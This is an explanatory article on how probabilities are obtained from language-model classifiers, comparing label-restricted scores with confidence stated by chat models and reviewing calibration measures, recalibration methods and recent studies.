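# Calibration of label-restricted classifiers compared with probabilities stated by chat models

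## How a language model's probabilities are obtained and tested

A language model can work as a classifier, sorting texts into categories such as spam and not spam. Users usually want a probability along with the category so they can decide what to do next. A company may let software handle the messages that the model sorts with high confidence and pass the rest to its staff. This only works if the classifier is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

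There are two common ways to get a probability from a language model. One is to compute it from the model's output, using only the allowed categories. The other is to ask a chat model to state how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the same model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on the other. It therefore matters which one a test measured.

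### Two probabilities for one message

Suppose a customer writes to a software company, "I was charged twice this month and now I can't log in." The message has to go to the billing, technical or account queue. Billing looks most likely, but account is also plausible.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it computes a raw number called a logit. Say that after the message, and an instruction to name the queue, the logits are 3 for "billing", 2 for "account" and 0 for "technical". To get probabilities, one raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, an operation called the softmax. Here the powers are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5, so billing gets 0.705, account 0.260 and technical 0.035. For a message x and a label l with logit z_l, the general formula is

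```
p(l | x) = exp(z_l) / sum of exp(z_l') over all allowed labels l'
```

A label score is the probability a model gives to one label divided by the total probability it gives to all the allowed labels. A model that must answer from a fixed set of labels and returns a label score for each is a label-restricted classifier. Over its whole vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the model might give "billing" a probability of only 0.30, "account" 0.11 and "technical" 0.015, with the rest spread over openings like "The" or "Sure". Dividing by the labels' total scales these three probabilities up until they add to 1, but discards any information about the model's uncertainty in the probabilities of the other tokens. A token score is a probability taken from the words of an answer without restricting the vocabulary to the labels.

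When a label has several tokens, its usual score is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, divided by the sum of these products over all labels. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) and *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) both arrange the labels as a tree for this purpose, so that labels that begin with the same tokens, such as "very positive" and "very negative", share a path until their tokens differ.

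Long labels tend to lose under the product, because each further token multiplies the score by a number below one. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) documents this effect. The common remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the label's tokens, but this can favour long labels instead. Suppose the third queue were named "account access", with a probability of 0.10 for the first token and 0.95 for the second, against 0.30 for "billing". The product for "account access" is 0.095, so "billing" wins. The averaged score is the square root of 0.095, about 0.31, so "account access" wins, only because its second word is easy to predict from its first. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) distinguishes the normalised products, which are the model's own distribution over the label strings, from the averaged scores, which are a heuristic without that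 meaning. Two studies can therefore report different numbers as "the model's probability" for the same model and labels.

These methods require access to logits or to log-probabilities, their normalised form, which some companies do not provide. For *Safety-Flag*, a content moderation benchmark, Hu (2026) could get label scores through OpenAI's API for GPT-4.1 mini but not for GPT-5.4 mini, for which the API does not return them. Other APIs return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), which classified speakers as healthy or having dementia, handled this by giving any label missing from the top five all the probability left over from those five. This is the highest probability the label could have, so it may be an overestimate.

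Asking the model works everywhere. A prompt for the support desk could run:

> Decide which queue this message belongs in: billing, technical or account. Write the name of the queue, then a whole number from 0 to 100 for your confidence that the queue is right, where 0 means no confidence and 100 means complete certainty.

The reply might be "billing, 90". Dividing 90 by 100 gives a stated confidence of 0.90, which papers call verbalised confidence. It need not match the label score of 0.705, because the model generates the "90" token by token, like any other text.

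Prompts vary a good deal between studies. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, use a prompt much like the one above and change the ends of the scale. Hu asks for a number from 1 to 10, and Cook and Song also try five phrases, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which they convert to 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%. In most of these set-ups, the model gives a number only for the label it chose. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instead ask about every option in turn, but these numbers need not add up to 100.

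P(True) combines the two approaches. The evaluator shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "true". The question is about confidence, as it is when the model states a number, but the probability comes from the logits.

### What it means for the numbers to be right

A classifier is perfectly calibrated for its chosen label if, for every p, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Because the definition applies to groups of answers, a single answer cannot show that a probability of 0.8 was wrong.

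Calibration can also be tested on the labels that were not chosen. In the example, account got 0.260. Of all the messages where account gets 0.260, about 26% should belong there, whether or not account was the top label. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, distinguish this per-label calibration from calibration of the top label, and from a stricter version in which the entire list of probabilities has to be right at once. A classifier can be calibrated on the top label but not on the others. When it gives its top label 0.7, that label may be right 70% of the time, while nearly all the other messages belong to technical, the queue it rates least likely. This would harm a desk that also copies a message to the account team whenever account gets more than 0.25, but not one that uses only the top label.

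The published figures also depend on which answers are scored. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense score all four options of each exam question, while most other studies score only the chosen answer, so their results are not directly comparable even when the measure has the same name.

### Measures of calibration and of ranking

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It groups answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds.

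Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

```
ECE = sum over bins m of (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − average confidence_m|
```

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the number of all answers.

Suppose classifier A sorts 100 support messages, gives a confidence of 0.95 every time, and gets 80 right. All the answers fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.95, so the ECE is 0.15. Classifier B also gets 80 right, but its confidence is 0.9 on 50 messages, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.7 on the other 50, of which it gets 35 right. Both groups lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, so the ECE is 0.

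A classifier can have an ECE of 0 and still be no help in choosing which messages to check by hand. Classifier C gets 80 of the 100 messages right and gives 0.8 on every one, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. If the staff can check 50 messages, with B they can choose the 50 that have a confidence of 0.7, which leaves 5 errors among the unchecked messages. With C they have to pick at random, which leaves 10 errors on average.

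The Brier score does separate B from C. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

```
Brier score = (1 / N) × sum of (confidence − outcome)²
```

Classifier A's squared error is 0.05² on each of its 80 right answers and 0.95² on each of its 20 wrong ones, for an average of 0.1825. B averages 0.15 and C averages 0.16, where lower is better.

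*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of models' self-assessments, splits the Brier score into three parts, using a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. The score equals a calibration term, minus a term for resolution (how far the accuracy of the groups differs from the overall accuracy), plus a term that depends only on the overall accuracy. All three classifiers are right 80% of the time, so the last term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each. Their Brier scores are therefore 0.0225 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.1825 for A, 0 − 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.15 for B, and 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16 for C. The accuracy term is by far the largest in each sum, which shows a weakness of the Brier score. A more accurate model can have a better score than a less accurate one even if its confidence is worse.

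The Brier score also has several versions. Suppose billing was the right queue for the message from the start of this example. Scoring only the chosen label gives (0.705 − 1)², about 0.087. Summing the squared errors over all three labels gives 0.156, and averaging them gives 0.052.

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. Scored only on whether the chosen label was right, A has a log loss of 0.640, B 0.468 and C 0.500. The penalty grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer nears 1. This makes log loss awkward for stated confidence, because a chat model that writes "100" for even one wrong answer has an infinite log loss unless the researcher caps the numbers below 1.

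AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. Classifier B has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which gives 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 45 × 15 = 675 of them, the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.7. Another 750 pairs are ties. B's AUROC is therefore (675 + 750 / 2) / 1,600, or about 0.66. A and C each have an AUROC of 0.5 because all their pairs are ties.

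AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not on their size. If B gave 0.99 and 0.97 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, its AUROC would still be 0.66, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.18. These higher numbers would badly mislead anyone who read them as probabilities, but they would not change which messages to check first.

AURC is the measure closest to the desk's own problem. It is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on up to the full set. With ties in random order, A and C each have an AURC of 0.20, which equals their error rate, and B has 0.13. Its drawback is that it rewards accuracy as well as ranking. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence has an AURC of 0.05, far better than B's, although its confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong.

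| Classifier (80 of 100 right) | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.640 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B: 0.9 or 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.468 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| C: always 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

### Correcting the numbers with labelled examples

The gap between A and C is easy to close. Both give one number to every message, and A's number is too high. Anyone with some messages whose right queue is known can see this and replace 0.95 with 0.8. Fitting such a correction is called recalibration, and the best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2017. (The idea is older. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.)

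The method divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. This difference is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Log-odds of 4 give a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. A temperature of 4 reduces the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Temperatures above 1 make a classifier less confident, and temperatures below 1 make it more confident. The best T is the one that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples not used in training. For classifier A, with right and wrong as the two outcomes, it is about 2.1, which changes every 0.95 to 0.8 and makes A the same as C.

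Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence, but it doesn't change the chosen labels or the accuracy, because dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest. With two labels, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, because confidence rises with the size of the log-odds at any temperature. For example, if two messages have log-odds of 4 and 2, their confidences are 0.98 and 0.88 before the correction, and 0.73 and 0.62 at temperature 4. The correction therefore gives a desk no new information about which messages are likely to be wrong. Because the order stays the same, so do AUROC and AURC, and A's AUROC remains at 0.5.

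With three or more labels, temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the order of labels within each answer, but it can change the order of answers by confidence. For example, if the best logit leads the other two by 1 and 10 for one message, and leads both by 2 for another, their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79 at temperature 1. At temperature 4 they are 0.54 and 0.45, which reverses their order. AUROC can therefore shift a little.

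Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling gives exactly the same result with log-probabilities as with logits, so it can be used with any interface that returns a probability for every label. One can also apply it to stated confidence by converting the stated number to log-odds. A stated confidence of 100 cannot be corrected this way, because its log-odds are infinite and remain infinite after division by any temperature.

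Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and document classifiers of the time. It reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For document classifiers, the ECE fell from 8.02% to 4.11% on a set of newsgroup posts but rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%, on Reuters news articles, where the classifier was already well calibrated.

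Two older methods are more flexible. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. The added number matters when a two-label classifier favours one label regardless of the message. A temperature can reduce this bias, but only Platt scaling can move a probability across 0.5, which changes some of the classifier's answers. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy should not fall as the score rises. It fits a step function that never decreases, so all scores on the same step get the same probability. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it did better than temperature scaling on both versions of a movie-review dataset, with an ECE of 1.65% against 2.56% on the five-label version. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, where it left the same 110-layer network with an ECE of 4.99%.

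A more flexible correction can also go wrong more easily on a small sample. Guo and colleagues tried a version of Platt scaling for many classes that fits a number for every pair of classes, and on CIFAR-100 it raised that network's ECE to 25.49%. Mattei and Loureiro show that fitting even a single temperature can fail. If the labelled sample happens to contain no wrong answers, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature goes to zero, so the fit pushes every probability towards 1. A simple safeguard they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

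All of these corrections may fail if later messages differ from the labelled ones. They also require labels, which cost money. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, try to avoid the need for labels by fitting a chat model's temperature to the probabilities of its base model, the version trained only to predict text, which is often better calibrated.

### Why the same classifier can have several ECEs

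Studies of calibration report ECE more often than any other figure, but it depends on choices unrelated to the classifier, such as the bins. Suppose a classifier D reverses B's results, getting 35 of the 50 messages with a confidence of 0.9 right and 45 of the 50 with a confidence of 0.7. With ten bins of equal width, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in each group, so the ECE is 0.2. With two bins split at 0.5, all 100 messages fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8. The ECE is then 0, even though D is less accurate when it is more confident.

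Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, this kind of cancellation from binning can hide miscalibration but never add any. They then measured the calibration error of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after Platt scaling. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, and at least twice that with finer bins. Some of the success of recalibration in earlier papers was therefore due to the coarse bins.

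Using many bins makes ECE too high on small samples, because ECE adds up absolute distances and chance deviations in different bins don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives ten answers in a bin a probability of 0.8, eight should be right, but often seven or nine will be. The average gap is about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for a bin of 1,000 answers. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time, and the measured error was systematically well above zero. The paper also found that the best number of bins grows with the sample, and that bins with equal numbers of answers give estimates closer to the true calibration error than bins of equal width.

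Equal-width bins do especially badly when most of the confidences are high, as they tend to be with modern models, because nearly all the answers fall into the last bin or two and the others are almost empty. Stated confidences make this worse, because chat models tend to give a few round numbers. Dai and Wang use ten bins as their standard and repeat the calculation with 15 bins and with bins that adapt to the data, which seems a sensible precaution.

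High accuracy can also make a classifier's confidence look better than it is. A classifier that is right 98% of the time and always gives a confidence of 1 has an ECE of only 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges this weakness but still reports ECE. The difference between an ECE of 0.02 on an easy task and 0.08 on a hard one may reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than the quality of the confidence scores.

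These errors can change which correction a researcher chooses. Roelofs and colleagues compared three corrections (temperature scaling, isotonic regression, and replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin) on ten image classifiers. The same correction came out best under the usual ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, and under their most careful estimate for only three of the ten classifiers. Agreement rose to seven with a version of ECE that uses bins holding equal numbers of examples and adds more bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence. The Brier score and log loss need no bins, and on a test of a few hundred answers, a difference in either is easier to trust than a difference of a few points in ECE.

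## Factual questions, compared in 2023 and re-tested in 2026

Much of the early evidence on the two kinds of probability comes from factual questions, such as who the first president of the United States was. A model can answer these by choosing an option or by writing an answer in its own words, and this difference matters a great deal.

### Base models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They showed each question with lettered options and compared the probabilities of the letters, which amounts to a label score. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks, on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common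 misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks, so easy questions alone don't explain the good results.

The models had to see the options before choosing, because otherwise the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.5 to "George Washington", 0.3 to "Washington" and 0.1 to "General Washington". The total for George Washington is 0.9, but no single wording has a token score above 0.5, which is far too low if such answers are right 90% of the time. When Washington is option (B), the model can put the whole 0.9 on one letter.

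Even in this format, accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Including twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help. Classifiers with a label such as "other" may have the same problem.

The same study introduced P(True) to score answers that a model has given in its own words. Kadavath and colleagues offered the model "true" and "false" as options (A) and (B), so P(True) is a label score with two labels. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 0.5. Solved examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

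All these results were for base models. In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. Its label scores looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by 2.5 (a temperature of 2.5) largely fixed them, and the same temperature worked on three sets of questions. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.98 into 0.83.

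OpenAI described a similar loss in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated, but post-training damaged its calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, a version trained further on examples of good replies, and that second version after more training on pairs of better and worse replies. It measured confidence as the probability of an answer's meaning, pooled over its different wordings. Only the version trained on pairs was significantly miscalibrated. The first two kinds of training minimise log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, while the training on pairs does not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also raise the possibility that some of the damage comes from the chat format in which researchers had always tested such models.

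### Asking chat models for a number

By 2023 the most widely used language models had been trained with RLHF, and some of their developers did not give users token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether stated confidence could replace those probabilities. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA. The models answered in their own words.

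One prompt asked for only the model's best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess was correct. Other prompts asked for the answer first and the probability in a second step. Another asked for several guesses, each with its own probability, which makes the model consider alternatives before it commits to a number.

Tian and colleagues estimated conditional probabilities for comparison by asking each question ten times and counting how often each answer appeared. An answer given in seven of the ten replies had an estimated probability of 0.7. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than these estimates, often with about half the ECE. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated confidence was better on some measures, but much less consistently.

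The conditional probabilities were estimated from only ten samples per question, which probably put them at a disadvantage. A model that gives its answer a probability of exactly 0.8 on every question and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0. But by chance, that answer will turn up six times in ten samples for one question and ten times for another, and it is no more likely to be right when it turns up ten times. Using the sampled shares as confidence therefore gives an ECE of about 0.10, however many questions there are. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the shares carry some information as well as noise, but part of the gap that Tian and colleagues found may come from the sampling.

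Tian and colleagues showed that chat models can state useful probabilities for facts, but did not compare these with probabilities normalised over a fixed set of answers. Their evidence is therefore also indirect for a label-restricted classifier. A free-form answer shares probability with everything else the model could have written, including other wordings of the same answer, while a label shares it only with the other labels. Someone also has to decide whether free-form answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington" count as the same reply. If messages like the one in the support-desk example belong to billing 70% of the time, the label score of 0.705 is about right and the token score of 0.30 is far too low.

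### High numbers that rank answers poorly

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic about stated confidence in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on eight datasets, including arithmetic, common sense, law and business ethics. With a simple prompt, most of the stated numbers were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, much like the numbers people use in conversation. The average ECE was 0.520 for GPT-3 and 0.377 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did much better, at 0.180, but its AUROC was only 0.627, so even its confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

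Better prompts lowered the ECE but did little to help stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The clearest case is GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, when it reasoned step by step before answering. It got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, because the prompt had made it more accurate, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance.

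Agreement among repeated answers separated GPT-3.5's correct answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. When the model reasoned step by step and stated its confidence once, its AUROC averaged 0.564 over five datasets. When Xiong and colleagues had it answer five times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence, the average was 0.730. On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927.

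Xiong and colleagues' results contradict those of Tian and colleagues less than the headline findings suggest, because Tian and colleagues' main claim was about ECE. In their tests, stated confidence had beaten an estimate close to the share of matching answers. Xiong and colleagues also tried the prompt that asks for several guesses with a probability each. With a single reply, it gave GPT-3.5 an average ECE of 0.178, slightly below the 0.187 from agreement among five replies, but its AUROC was 0.652, well below the 0.730 from agreement. On these datasets, stated confidence with a good prompt was about as well calibrated as agreement but worse at picking out errors.

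The order of a model's guesses may also be more reliable than the numbers it attaches to them. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 for several guesses in each of five replies and computed probabilities only from the order of the guesses. This method gave an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement.

The 2023 paper also compared stated confidence with methods that use the model's internal probabilities, and described the gap as narrow. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for the internal methods. The difference is small, but 0.522 is close to chance (0.5), so stated confidence would give a user almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

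More recent results are still mixed. For chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence was near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. The spread of the models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better. *I-CALM* (2026) found stated confidence and token probabilities about equally well calibrated for GPT-4o mini on PopQA, another set of factual questions, although the two measures had a correlation of only about 0.54.

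### The same answers scored after different prompts

Some of this disagreement may come from the prompts and have little to do with the models. A token score depends on the text before the answer. Some studies compute it after a plain question, and others after a prompt that also asks for a confidence. Changing the prompt usually changes the answers too, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference in the results.

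Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, separated the two effects. They ran Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a best guess and a probability, once for each question. This fixed the answer, its stated confidence, and whether it was right. They then computed the token score of the same answer when placed after different texts, averaging the log-probabilities for answers of several tokens.

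The tests covered five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU, giving 20 pairs of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 answers each. In the main experiment, the models never saw answer options, even for SciQ and MMLU.

Kim and Kang compared three contexts. In the bare context, the prompt is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the answer. The second moves "Answer:" from the prompt into the reply. The third is the context in which the model originally produced the answer, with the full confidence prompt and a reply that starts with "Guess:". The averages over the 20 settings were as follows.

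| Score for the same answers | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |
| Token score, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token score, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 | 0.511 |
| Token score, confidence prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |

Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the token score in the bare context (0.702 to 0.568), but a lower one under the confidence prompt, where the token score reached 0.757. The token score ranked answers better under the confidence prompt in all 20 settings.

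The average ECE of the token score hardly changes because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. In the bare context, the ECEs of stated confidence and the token score differ by 0.304 on average, regardless of which is lower. Switching to the confidence prompt changes this difference by 0.287 on average, almost as much. In 8 of the 20 settings, the switch reverses which score is better calibrated, with 95% intervals that exclude a tie in both contexts. Which score has the higher AUROC also reverses in 8 settings, or in 13 if the intervals are ignored.

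The ECE shifts mostly because the average token score is 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 under the confidence prompt. The first is usually below the share of right answers and the second is always above it, so which is closer depends on how hard the questions are. If every answer had exactly the average score and 70% of the answers were right, the ECE would be 0.55 in the bare context and 0.03 under the confidence prompt. If only 30% were right, it would be 0.15 and 0.43. The real settings follow this pattern, with the confidence prompt giving the token score a lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above one half and in none where it was below.

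The wording of the instruction seems to matter most here. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a short guess, without asking for a probability. The AUROC of the token score rose from 0.549 to 0.722, and its average rose from 0.185 to 0.562. The higher average alone can't explain the higher AUROC. A plausible reason for the higher AUROC is that a chat model given only a question may begin with "The" or "Sure", and the probability of such openings varies between questions regardless of whether the answer is right. Also asking for a probability changed the AUROC by only 0.002 when the reply began with "Guess:".

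Much of the disagreement between contexts therefore arises because the bare question is a poor baseline for short answers. When Kim and Kang started from the short-guess instruction instead, moving to the confidence prompt changed the ECE difference by 0.113 and the AUROC difference by 0.050, and each of the reversals could have been due to chance.

The confidence prompt has an advantage because the model generated these answers under it, picking the most likely token at each step, which favours a high score in that context. To check how much this matters, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction. For these, the token score had an AUROC of 0.775 under the short-guess prompt, 0.730 under the confidence prompt and 0.573 in the bare context. A token score seems to rank answers best under the prompt that produced them, but any instruction to answer briefly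 is much better than none.

The shift was at least as large in bigger models, including Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and a 14-billion-parameter version of Ministral. In base models, the shift measured by ECE was about half as large, and the AUROC of their token scores rose under the confidence prompt in only 9 of 20 settings. The base-model figures are less reliable because these models often did not follow the requested format, and for one of them only 12% of the questions could be used.

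### What this does to the 2023 result

On average, Kim and Kang found the token score better calibrated than the stated probability in every context, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found for the large commercial models. The token score was better at ranking only when the prompt asked for a short answer. Kim and Kang tested much smaller models and took token scores directly from the logits, whereas Tian and colleagues used sampled estimates, so there was no original token score to reproduce. The different results are therefore not a failed replication.

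The token score's low ECE in the bare context may also be misleading. The models got fewer than half of the questions right on average when they answered without options, so a score that is low for almost every answer will be close to their accuracy even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The token score's AUROC of 0.568 suggests that this is largely what happened. Under the confidence prompt, the token score beats stated confidence on both ECE and AUROC, but its ECE of 0.308 is still far too high for anyone to use the scores as probabilities.

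How researchers mark answers can also affect the comparison. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one. On the 15 settings without TruthfulQA, requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387 and moved the ECE difference by 0.181 in the bare context, always in favour of the token score. Under the confidence prompt, the difference moved by only 0.005 because both scores were already too high. Changing how the ECE was estimated had a much smaller effect, at most 0.027 on average.

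Recalibration removes the difference in level, but only in the context where it was fitted. After isotonic regression, the Brier score of the token score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 under the confidence prompt, so the ranking was still better under the confidence prompt. When Kim and Kang fitted the correction in one context and used it in the other, the Brier score was 0.124 worse in one direction and 0.149 worse in the other. For comparison, always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. A company that rewrites its prompt should refit the correction.

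Stated confidence can also depend on how an answer is worded. Xiong and colleagues had argued that one of its advantages is that it applies to an answer's meaning rather than its exact words. Kim and Kang tested this by putting answers into a model's reply and letting it write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form of the same answer. They gave correct answers only 0.056 more than plausible wrong ones, which were mistakes other models had made on the same questions. The wording of a correct answer could therefore affect confidence more than whether the answer was correct, at least for these small models, which tend to state high probabilities anyway.

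### When the answer is a letter

Kim and Kang also ran SciQ and MMLU as multiple-choice tests, the part of the study closest to classification. Each question had four options, and the model answered with a letter. They used one prompt to get the letter alone and a second to get the letter and a probability. Each shift below is how much the difference between stated confidence and the token score changes when the second prompt replaces the first.

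| Model | Accuracy, SciQ / MMLU | ECE shift, SciQ / MMLU | AUROC shift, SciQ / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.907 / 0.715 | 0.002 / 0.046 | 0.007 / 0.021 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.822 / 0.646 | 0.020 / 0.057 | 0.019 / 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.929 / 0.786 | 0.010 / 0.031 | 0.005 / 0.026 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.964 / 0.857 | 0.343 / 0.148 | 0.173 / 0.122 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.924 / 0.766 | 0.038 / 0.012 | 0.049 / 0.004 |

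The context now has little effect for four of the five models. The ECE shift averages 0.071 over the ten settings, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B. The same score has the better AUROC under both prompts in every setting. The score with the better ECE clearly changes between prompts in one setting, and it also changes in four others, where the reversal could be chance.

The fixed options account for only part of this improvement. Both prompts instruct the model to give only a letter, so they should be compared with the short-guess instruction in the free-text tests, where the ECE shift was 0.113 rather than 0.287. On that comparison, the lettered format moderately improves calibration for the group as a whole, with one model as a large exception.

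Kim and Kang published the shifts for this format but not the ECE of either score, so their results don't show which was better calibrated. Their score for a letter is also a token score, meaning the letter's probability among all possible tokens. If Qwen3.5-9B gives much of its probability to other ways to begin its answer after one prompt and little after the other, dividing by the total for the four letters could remove much of its shift. If the prompt changes the letters' probabilities relative to one another, a label score would shift too.

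## Multiple-choice exams before and after chat training

Unlike Kim and Kang, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report the ECE of lettered answers. They used MMLU and compared each chat model with its base model.

### Six models in three versions

The six open models come from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and have 4 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers read the probabilities of the letters A to D from the logits in three setups: the base model with a plain prompt, the chat model with the same prompt, and the chat model with its chat template. The template adds markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Testing the chat model without it separates the effect of chat training from the effect of the template.

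| Model | ECE, base model | ECE, chat model, no template | ECE, chat model, template | Accuracy, base / chat with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% / 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% / 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% / 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% / 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% / 58.1% |
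| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% / 74.5% |

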